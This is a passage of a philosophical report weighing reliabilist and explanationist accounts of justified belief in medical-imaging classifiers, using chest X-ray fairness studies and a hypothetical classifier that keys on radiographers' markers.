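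Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, found this pattern across many models. They tested 117 chest X-ray classifiers, built on nine image networks, on data from the two hospitals that had recorded race (MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert). No classifier had a statistically significant difference in AUC between racial groups at either hospital. But false alarm rates differed significantly between groups in 107 classifiers on MIMIC-CXR and 54 on CheXpert. In the typical classifier, the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates was 12 false alarms per 100 healthy scans on MIMIC-CXR and 6 on CheXpert. The pattern persisted after training on racially balanced data and also appeared in classifiers built on a network with random parameters.

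The AUC result is less reassuring because some of the groups were small. On MIMIC-CXR, the test could typically detect only differences above about 0.08. Pooling hospitals can also create misleading gaps. With all patients pooled, one classifier wrongly flagged 34 percent of Asian patients' scans for a collapsed lung and 11 percent of Hispanic patients'. But all the Hispanic patients came from MIMIC-CXR and about three-quarters of the Asian patients came from CheXpert, so part of the gap may have been a difference between hospitals.

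Researchers could make these measurements without knowing what the networks detected, but they had to suspect that race might matter and have a record of it. Only two of the six chest X-ray collections that Lotfinia and colleagues used recorded race. The suspicion came from the history of unequal medical care, not from examining a network. This weakens the argument that good tests require insight into the model, since the test was possible here even though neither experts nor heatmaps could provide that insight.

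Error rates are measured against labels based on doctors' diagnoses. If doctors have missed a disease more often in one group, the labels will contain the same mistakes. Suppose 100 patients in a group are ill and doctors diagnosed only 80. A model that repeats the doctors' judgements exactly will seem to find every case, but it actually finds only 80 percent. Glocker and colleagues warn that resampling cannot correct this kind of error, and that somebody would have to re-examine the scans. So even for a reliabilist, a low error rate measured against biased labels is weak evidence that a model is reliable.

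### Error rates at the next hospital

On a reliabilist reading, justification depends on the error rates for each group. A doctor's beliefs are justified if they are true often enough for patients of each race at her hospital, whether or not the model can recognize race. If they are not true often enough for some group, she has a reason to distrust the model for those patients, even if she knows nothing about grey levels. Hospitals can also act on the error rates. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest examining the decision threshold for each group before retraining a model, because changing the threshold can directly alter the number of false alarms and missed cases.

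An explanationist can object that these rates describe one hospital, and that we cannot predict what will happen at another without knowing what produces the rates. Some evidence supports this worry. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), Yang and colleagues trained models on X-rays, eye images and skin images and found that all of them encoded demographic information. Lotfinia and colleagues report that models Yang's team had corrected to be fair on their original data were not consistently fair on new data. In MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, Haoran Zhang, one of the Yang study's lead authors, advises hospitals with enough data to train models on their own patients.

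Sutariya and Petersen also found larger gaps at a second hospital. They trained models on MIMIC-CXR and tried three ways of preparing the X-rays to hide race. The table shows the results for two of these methods on CheXpert.

| Preparation | AUC for race | AUC for disease | Average gap in disease AUC between races |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.623 | 0.742 | 0.078 |
| Cropping to a box around the lungs | 0.593 | 0.738 | 0.068 |
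| Blacking out everything outside the lungs | 0.566 | 0.696 | 0.079 |

At the hospital that supplied the training data, the gap was only about 0.03 for all three. Cropping reduced the encoding of race on CheXpert with almost no loss in diagnostic performance. Blacking out the surroundings reduced it more, but left the gap as wide as before and made diagnosis worse. Someone who chose the model that encoded race least would therefore have picked blacking out, which was the wrong preparation.

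Other results suggest that knowing how a model uses race would not predict its errors elsewhere. Glocker and colleagues tested each model on the other hospital's patients. For "no finding", the error rate for Black patients was 23 percent on CheXpert and 25 percent on MIMIC-CXR, whichever hospital had supplied the training data. The gap seemed to depend on which patients were tested. Kim and colleagues found that the model that depended most on race had the smallest racial gap in AUC, while the one that depended least had one of the largest. The gaps varied with how common each disease was in each group, so a developer could have forecast them better by studying the next hospital's patients than by studying the model.

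Explanationists can still point to Lotter, who reduced a difference in underdiagnosis between racial groups by setting a separate threshold for each X-ray view. A hospital that knows the view matters can look at how it takes its own X-rays and expect problems before counting any errors. This is an advantage over having only a table of error rates, but the useful knowledge is again about how hospitals work, and nobody had to trace the model's calculation from the view to the diagnosis to get it.

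### Whether race is a shortcut

Gichoya and colleagues define race as a social, political and legal construct that depends on how others see a person and how that person identifies. They note that people differ more genetically within races than between them. Official records of race are also imperfect. Lotfinia and colleagues had to assign each MIMIC-CXR patient the race recorded most often across their admissions, and Gichoya and colleagues left out Hispanic patients because the collections recorded them differently.

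A network that predicts race has therefore found some mixture of things that correlate with the category in these hospitals, rather than a physical property called race. The mixture may include body shape, the effects of illness and the choice of machine. Calling race a shortcut feature treats this mixture as one thing, although its parts may behave differently when conditions change. The X-ray view, for example, will stop predicting race if a hospital begins to take every X-ray from the same angle. Lung damage from years of polluted air might also be more common in one group, and a model that uses such damage may be using a sign of disease.

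Whether the signal counts as a shortcut also depends on the definition. Under Steinmann and colleagues' definition it does, because a patient's race is irrelevant to whether a scan shows fluid around the lungs (an effusion). Under Bellamy and colleagues' causal definition, it depends on whether the link between race and disease disappears where people use the model. The odds of an effusion were about 1.9 times as high for White patients' scans as for Black patients' in MIMIC-CXR, and about 1.4 times as high in CheXpert, which comes from a second hospital. Because the link was weaker there but did not disappear, it is unclear whether the signal is a shortcut under the causal definition.

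There is little reason to expect such a link to stay fixed. It depends partly on who can afford treatment, where people live and work, and which patients a hospital admits, all of which can change while patients' lungs stay the same. Boge's hidden but stable proxies would therefore be a poor analogy. Glocker and colleagues cite research showing that a model sometimes has to use group membership to treat groups fairly, so hiding race completely may not be the remedy.

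## Does justification require knowing the mechanism

Anna and Ben are doctors at hospitals A and B, respectively. Both have read a report that a pneumonia classifier was right about 95 percent of test scans from A, and both believe its outputs. Neither knows that the classifier follows the marker rule. The radiographers at A keep their habits this year, so Anna's beliefs are true for 95 percent of her patients. At B every scan has a marker, so Ben's beliefs are true for 10 percent of his.

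A reliabilist can fault Ben's beliefs without asking what he understands about the classifier, because the process he relies on fails at his hospital. Anna's case is harder because she understands no more than Ben does, yet she is nearly always right.

### Evidence from outside the algorithm

In *Beyond transparency*, Juan Durán contrasts two definitions of justified belief in an algorithm's output. The one he opposes requires that someone show how the algorithm arrived at the output and that the believer have reason to accept that account. His own, computational reliabilism, holds that a belief is justified if and only if a reliable algorithm produced the output. Such an algorithm gives true outputs most of the time, and its developers must have built and maintained it using what he calls reliability indicators. These include tests, expert knowledge and criticism from other scientists, none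 of which requires anyone to trace the calculation.

The table applies several of these indicators to the marker rule.

| Indicator | Would it have exposed the marker rule? |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-back scans from A | No, because the rule scores 95% |
| Retraining with randomly assigned labels | No |
| Tests on data unlike the training data | Yes, if the scans come from a hospital like B |
| Expert knowledge | Yes, if the expert knows how both hospitals use markers |
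| Connection with established medical knowledge | It would raise doubts, but also about a network that had learned the lung sign |
| Other groups' attempts to repeat the result | Yes, once a group tries at a hospital like B |

Retraining a network with random labels shows whether it is finding a real pattern or memorizing. A marker in the scans would not predict random labels, and accuracy on new scans would drop to about 50 percent. This drop would confirm that something in the scans had predicted the original labels, but it could have been the marker.

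The indicator about medical knowledge comes from Durán's objection to "just a bunch of data analysis", meaning algorithms that ignore the concepts and theories of their field. A network trained only on scans and labels fits this description whichever feature it learns. Durán allows that researchers can justify such a network's outputs afterwards, for instance by running clinical trials of a drug it suggests.

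Someone applying computational reliabilism would therefore have caught the marker if they had chosen the right test or asked the right expert. The theory also has the expected implication for Ben's case, since Durán accepts that an algorithm may be reliable in one place and unreliable in another. He suggests this explains the difficulties with Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for advising on cancer treatment. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local doctors' best judgement.

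Durán's verdict on Anna is less clear, because he does not think accuracy is enough for justification. He discusses a 2016 network that the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained on more than 1,850 identity photographs to distinguish criminals from other people. Its AUC was 0.954. (Durán describes this as being right about 95 percent of the time, but AUC measures how well the network ranks criminals above other people.) He says that however accurate the network is, its output does not justify believing that someone is a criminal, because what counts as criminal depends on laws and social conditions that the network ignores.

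Any reliabilist can reject the network as unreliable if it would do badly on photographs from elsewhere. But if it would do well everywhere and belief in its outputs would still be unjustified, then justification requires something besides reliability. Durán seems to accept this, since he calls technical performance necessary but not sufficient. His view is therefore stricter than pure reliabilism, and Anna's beliefs may not meet its standard. But they lack a connection between the classifier and medical knowledge, which the classifier's developers could have supplied without Anna understanding how it works.

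Paul Humphreys has argued that success rates are insufficient for another reason. He thinks one egregious mistake, such as a face-recognition system identifying an innocent person as a criminal, can be enough to stop calling the system reliable, even if its success rate hardly changes. Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (2025) replies that such errors occur when a reliability indicator is inadequate, incorrect or missing. A hospital could also count serious errors separately. At hospital A, the marker rule misses the pneumonia patients who did not look seriously ill to the radiographers, and the hospital can find out how many of them come to harm.

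### Asking what an explanation is for

A more sceptical argument, published in 2020, is that there may be no black-box problem to solve. Words such as "interpretable" and "explainable" lack a precise meaning when applied to algorithms. People who demand interpretability usually want it as a means to something else, such as justified belief or protection against discrimination. They would do better to ask what serves that end, which may not require interpreting the algorithm.

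This argument works well for Ben. He wants correct diagnoses at B, and his hospital could pick ten scans at random and check the diagnoses. The marker rule has about a 0.2 percent chance of getting five or more right, and the lung rule has about a 0.1 percent chance of getting fewer than five right. Ten scans are enough to distinguish the rules without knowing what either responds to. The argument works less well when such a test is impossible or unethical, as it was for the hospitals that could not send asthmatics home to see how many died.

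*Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (Smart, James and colleagues, 2020) argues that people who adopt machine learning are already reliabilists about it, although they do not say so. They use models that nobody can explain, because the models usually work. The paper compares this with trusting an expert birdwatcher who, like the chicken-sexer, cannot say how she tells birds apart. Durán makes a similar suggestion about forensic experts who rely on face-recognition software with a good record.

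The adoption of a classifier is weak evidence that its users are reliabilists. A hospital may buy one because it is cheap or because a regulator has approved it. A doctor who cites the classifier's good test record is giving evidence for her belief, and many opponents of reliabilism would also want her to have that evidence. Even if users are reliabilists, that does not make reliabilism true.

Smart and colleagues say that a model is reliable only within a restricted domain and that users should keep checking whether it still fits the population. They illustrate this with dragonflies, whose position is much like Ben's. Dragonflies find water by the way its surface polarizes light, so they often land in pools of oil, which polarizes light more strongly.

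The paper's title refers to moral justification. If a court uses a risk score to keep someone in prison, they should be able to challenge the score and hold somebody responsible for it. A high success rate doesn't let them do either. This is a good objection to relying on accuracy alone when deciding how to treat people, but it doesn't settle whether the court's belief about the person's risk is justified.

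### Thermometers, simulations and mathematicians

In *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, Duede (2022) assumes that scientists can be justified in relying on neural networks and asks what justifies them. He argues that a good record on test data is not enough, because networks with equal scores can behave differently in use and real data may contain too many kinds of unusual case for any test set to cover. Scientists could discard the bad networks if they could see what each one had learned, but networks are too opaque for this.

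Scientists can trust an instrument without knowing how it works if they have good reason to believe that a physical process connects it to what it measures. People used mercury thermometers before they could explain why mercury expands when heated, and seventeenth-century astronomers used telescopes without understanding refraction. A computer simulation depends on equations and approximation methods that scientists understand, so in principle they could do the calculation by hand. Duede thinks a neural network is unlike both instruments and simulations, because no direct causal connection with the world produces its output and nobody knows which principles its calculation implements.

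Trusting a network is also unlike trusting an expert. A physicist can accept a theorem because a mathematician vouches for it, but only if somebody has checked the proof. Even if a network had reasons for its outputs, nobody could evaluate them. A heatmap estimates how the output would change if the input changed, which is not how scientists assess a colleague's reasons.

The marker rule is a useful test of the comparison with instruments because it is fully transparent once stated. Anna could apply it herself by glancing at the scan. At A, a causal chain also connects the disease to the output, through the radiographer's judgement. Yet the rule is a poor instrument, because radiographers' habits vary between hospitals, whereas mercury behaves the same way in all of them. The marker rule therefore differs from a thermometer in how stable the process connecting it to the world is, and making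 the rule transparent does not remove that difference.

This also suggests that Duede dismisses the comparison with physical instruments too quickly. An opaque network that responded to signs in the lung could be like an early telescope, connected to its object by a process that people had tested but could not yet explain. Duede concludes that networks need a new kind of justification. He expects experiments on the networks to help supply it, though he says current methods are not yet robust.

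Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, directs three objections at Durán's view. They concern how warrant is transmitted, whether anyone can assess an artefact's reliability without considering features inside it, and the opacity of errors. The two hospitals can illustrate all three:

- The developers at A may be competent and careful, but their care does not make Ben's beliefs any more likely to be true.
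- Two classifiers can have the same developers, training data and test scores although one has learned the marker and the other the lung sign.
- A doctor who sees a false alarm may be unable to tell whether it was an isolated mistake or a sign of a fault that will recur.

These are serious difficulties if the indicators are supposed to constitute justification. A pure reliabilist can instead treat them as evidence of justification, and evidence is sometimes misleading. On this view, justification depends on how often the classifier is right at each hospital.

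### What a doctor can tell her patient

Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, distinguishes two views about when a clinician may use the output of a black-box system. According to the Explanation View, she is justified in using it only if someone gives her an explanation that lets her understand why the system produced it. According to the Validation View, she is justified if the system has passed the standards of safety and reliability that apply to drugs and medical devices. Supporters of the Validation View point out that doctors prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody understands, because randomized trials have shown that they work.

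Holm defends the Explanation View for decisions that doctors and patients make together. In an example from Bjerring and Busch, a system recommends a double mastectomy for a woman with breast cancer. Her doctor can tell her that the system is accurate but not why it ranks this treatment above the others, which she needs to know to make an informed choice. Holm grants that validation may give a clinician good reason to think a system is right, and that this alone may sometimes justify deferring to it. His demand for explanations therefore comes from an ideal of how doctors should involve their patients, and is compatible with reliabilism about the doctor's belief.

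An explanation could still affect what Anna should believe. Suppose that a radiographer tells her that a patient looks seriously ill, and that the classifier then answers "pneumonia". At A, the radiographer's impression alone raises the odds of pneumonia from 1 to 1 to 19 to 1. If Anna takes the classifier's output as independent evidence of equal strength, she will multiply the odds by 19 again:

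19 × 19 = 361 to 1, or 99.7 percent.

The correct figure is still 95 percent, because the marker only reflects the radiographer's impression, and Anna has counted the same evidence twice. She could have seen this from an explanation that mentioned the marker.

In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) holds that opacity in medical models is a problem insofar as it threatens generalizability or good joint decisions by clinicians and machines. Of the remedies he compares, he prefers models that are interpretable by design to both reliabilism and explanations added afterwards. Anna's double counting supports his concern about joint decisions. But the hospital could also discover the overlap by checking how often patients have pneumonia when the radiographer and the classifier agree. It would find that pneumonia is no more common in those cases than when the radiographer alone thinks the patient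 looks ill.

### Reasons for thinking a system reliable

*Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* (Schmidt and Blatt, 2026) accepts the basic idea of computational reliabilism but argues that the process to be assessed includes the user. Its main example is a rescue robot with a map of radiation levels. A police officer who relies on the map needs to know that its designers intended it for radiation from solid objects, and that it may not show alpha or beta rays when gamma rays are also present. An untrained user may form false beliefs from the same map.

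The two hospitals show how large this effect can be. Suppose a third doctor, Clara, works at both, and nine in ten of her scans come from A. If she believes every output of the classifier, 86.5 percent of those beliefs will be true. If she ignores the classifier whenever she is at B, 95 percent of the beliefs she takes from it will be true. To do this, she only needs to know that the developers tested the classifier at A.

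Schmidt and Blatt also suggest that a process should need a higher success rate when the moral stakes are higher. Reliabilists can accept this more easily than the claim that reliability itself depends on the stakes. Goldman never fixed the required rate, so a rate of 95 percent could be high enough for one decision and too low for another.

Schmidt and Blatt's most important claim here is that responsible people need internal justification, meaning reasons they can state, for thinking that a system is reliable. Most users cannot assess a system themselves, so they have to depend on certifiers. Developers, they argue, should give these certifiers a "construction model", which lists the system's main parts and design choices, the problems the developers foresee and what they have done about them. They cite Alvarado for the point that nobody can judge what kinds of error are possible without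 some information of this kind.

A construction model for Anna's classifier would show that all the training scans came from A, so a certifier could ask how scans from B differ. It would not include the marker, because the developers never chose to use it. The construction model would therefore give the certifier some knowledge of the classifier, but far less than knowing how it reaches its answers.

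The demand for internal justification need not conflict with process reliabilism. Schmidt and Blatt acknowledge that process reliabilism can credit a person with knowledge even if nobody knows that her process is reliable. They are asking instead when people may rely on a system in practice. If Anna had believed the classifier without reading any report, Goldman could have been right to call her beliefs justified, and Schmidt and Blatt could also have been right to criticize her and her hospital for relying on a system they had no reason to trust.

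### From finding an error to justifying a belief

One argument for explanationism starts from the history of these discoveries:

1. People have found shortcuts by examining models that had passed the usual tests.
2. A belief based on a model's output is not justified while the model might have an undiscovered shortcut.
3. Therefore justified belief requires examining the model.

The first premise is true. Heatmaps revealed that a network was using the padding around pictures of aeroplanes, and readable rules revealed the problem with asthma. But tests exposed the language models that followed word-matching rules, the pneumonia network that did worse at new hospitals, and Hans. If the way people found an error determined what justification requires, those cases would show that justification requires tests. A radiographer might also have told a developer about the markers, but nobody would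 conclude that justified belief requires talking to a radiographer.

The argument depends on its second premise, which is too strong. Explanation methods also miss shortcuts, so even a model that experts have examined might contain one. The same standard would count against beliefs based on laboratory reports, as Safety* did.

Goldman's amendment about other available processes allows a weaker version of this requirement. If Anna had a reliable method for detecting shortcuts that would have led her to give up her beliefs, those beliefs might be unjustified because she did not use it. Heatmaps are not yet reliable enough, since they often highlight a tag that the model does not use. If Anna did learn about the marker, she could reasonably keep believing the outputs at A, though she should find out whether the radiographers plan to change anything.

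### Knowing the rule and knowing the hospital

A better argument for explanationism concerns new conditions. Testing a classifier at A shows how well it works there. To predict how well it will work at B or next year, we need to know which correlations will last, and opacity seems to hide this. Duede makes this point when he says that scientists can rarely assess when a given network will fail to generalize.

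The marker rule makes it possible to separate the knowledge of the model from the knowledge of the world. At any hospital, its accuracy is

If a model labels patients as ill exactly when they have a marker, its accuracy is (share of patients who are ill × share of ill patients with a marker) + (share who are healthy × share of healthy patients without one).

This is 95 percent at A (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.95) and 10 percent at B (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0). A developer has to know the rule to write the formula, but the numbers in it all describe the hospitals.

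| What a developer knows | What she can conclude about B |
|---|---|
| Only the test result from A | The result may not carry over |
| The classifier uses the marker | Its accuracy depends on how B uses markers, so she should ask |
| B marks every scan, and one patient in ten is ill | The classifier might fail, so she should test it there |
| All of this | The classifier will be right about 10% of patients |

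Knowing how the model works is therefore useful. A developer who also knows the hospital can work out the success rate without any test scans, and one who knows only the model can still work out what to ask. But she cannot learn from the model alone whether the correlation will last. Cynthia Rudin draws the same distinction in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), where "explanation" means an understanding of how a model works, not how the world works.

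The philosopher Emily Sullivan introduced the term "link uncertainty" for a lack of scientific evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon it is supposed to be about. In a 2022 paper, she argued that link uncertainty, rather than a model's complexity or opacity, limits how well people can use the model to understand the phenomenon. Her argument was about understanding, but extending it to justification seems reasonable here, because Anna could know the marker rule perfectly and still need evidence that markers are associated with pneumonia.

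An explanationist can reply that nobody knows which link to investigate until they know what the model responds to. This is often true in practice. A developer who knows that the classifier uses the marker can ask radiographers about it. Without that knowledge, she can only compare the classifier's outputs with diagnoses at one hospital after another. Both methods provide evidence about the link, but asking radiographers will usually take less work.

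Foreseeing a failure sometimes requires knowing both how a system works and what conditions it will face. Durán describes the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, which reused software from Ariane 4. The rocket's horizontal velocity was too large for the 16-bit integer the software used to store it, and the rocket went off course and destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch. An engineer who knew only the new rocket's velocities would have seen no reason to worry, and one who knew only how the software stored numbers might have assumed that 16 bits were enough, as they had been on Ariane 4. Durán thinks that formal verification, a mathematical check of the program, would have detected the problem. Engineers can check a number conversion this way because they can specify what it should do, but nobody has a comparable specification of what pneumonia looks like on a scan.

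The best argument that understanding a model's mechanism matters is that some failures are too harmful to discover by testing, and some conditions cannot be tested because they do not exist yet. But as with the stable proxy, this understanding serves as evidence that the model will stay reliable.

### A mechanism without a success rate

The opposite case challenges explanationists. Suppose that B replaces the classifier with one that follows the lung rule. A physiologist correctly explains to Ben why pneumonia produces the lung sign, but nobody has measured how often the sign is right. Ben now understands the mechanism, and it uses the feature doctors would want it to use. He believes every "pneumonia" output, but only about 39 percent of these beliefs are true. He can't learn the sign's error rates or the local rate of pneumonia from the explanation, because people can only learn these by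 counting.

In some fields, understanding a mechanism can make it unnecessary to count how often it gets the right answer. An engineer who has proved that a program multiplies correctly does not need to check a sample of its answers. Duede's account of simulations relies on a similar idea. But a diagnostic program's reliability also depends on how often a shadow on the lung accompanies pneumonia, which no proof about the program can show.

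Durán tries to make the same point with the network for recognizing criminals. He says that by the standard of transparency, belief in its outputs would count as justified, and that it is circular to justify an output by citing the functions that produced it. The example does not support this well, because Wu and Zhang appealed to their network's AUC, which they calculated by comparing outputs with labels. That is evidence from outside the algorithm. Transparency might even have revealed that the network was using something irrelevant, as Durán concedes in a footnote.

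Ben's case shows that grasping the mechanism is not sufficient for justification, so an explanation cannot replace testing. Explanationism, as defined at the start of the report, is consistent with this because it says only that some grasp of the mechanism is necessary. An explanationist can also require a good success rate, and can say that Anna has that but lacks an explanation.

### If everybody knew the success rates

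A thought experiment can separate disputes about justification from disputes about evidence. Suppose a trustworthy body published the future success rate of every classifier at every hospital, for each kind of output and each group of patients that doctors can distinguish. Suppose it also published the success rates of diagnoses that doctors reach by combining a classifier with their own judgement. Any objection that these figures would resolve was about the evidence for reliability.

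| Complaint | Would the figures answer it? |
|---|---|
| Duede: scientists cannot tell when a network will fail to generalize | Yes, for the hospitals covered |
| *The Allure of Simplicity*: opacity threatens generalizability and collaboration | Mostly |
| Schmidt and Blatt: users need reasons to think a system reliable | Yes, because users could cite the figures |
| Holm: patients need to know why a system favours a treatment | No, but this concerns shared decisions |
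| Smart and colleagues: people must be able to contest a decision | No, but this concerns moral justification |
| Explanationism: a justified belief also needs some grasp of the mechanism | No |

Only the last row concerns a dispute about whether the belief itself is justified. (Vandenburgh could still deny that Anna has knowledge, and so could Schmidt, Putora and Fijten.) To keep their position, explanationists have to say what is wrong with Anna's belief when she knows that 95 percent of such beliefs are true and that this rate will continue. They can correctly say that she does not understand why her patient's scan led to that diagnosis, but this objection, like the argument from Safety*, applies equally to an opaque network that uses the lungs.

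Reliabilists also have to accept a verdict that many people will find hard to believe, as they do with BonJour's clairvoyant. If no such figures exist and Anna has not even read the report from A, her beliefs still come from a process that is right 95 percent of the time. A process reliabilist who counts only the cases at A must call them justified, unless Anna is ignoring evidence against them. Giving Anna the test report would remove much of the discomfort, even though it contains nothing about how the classifier works.
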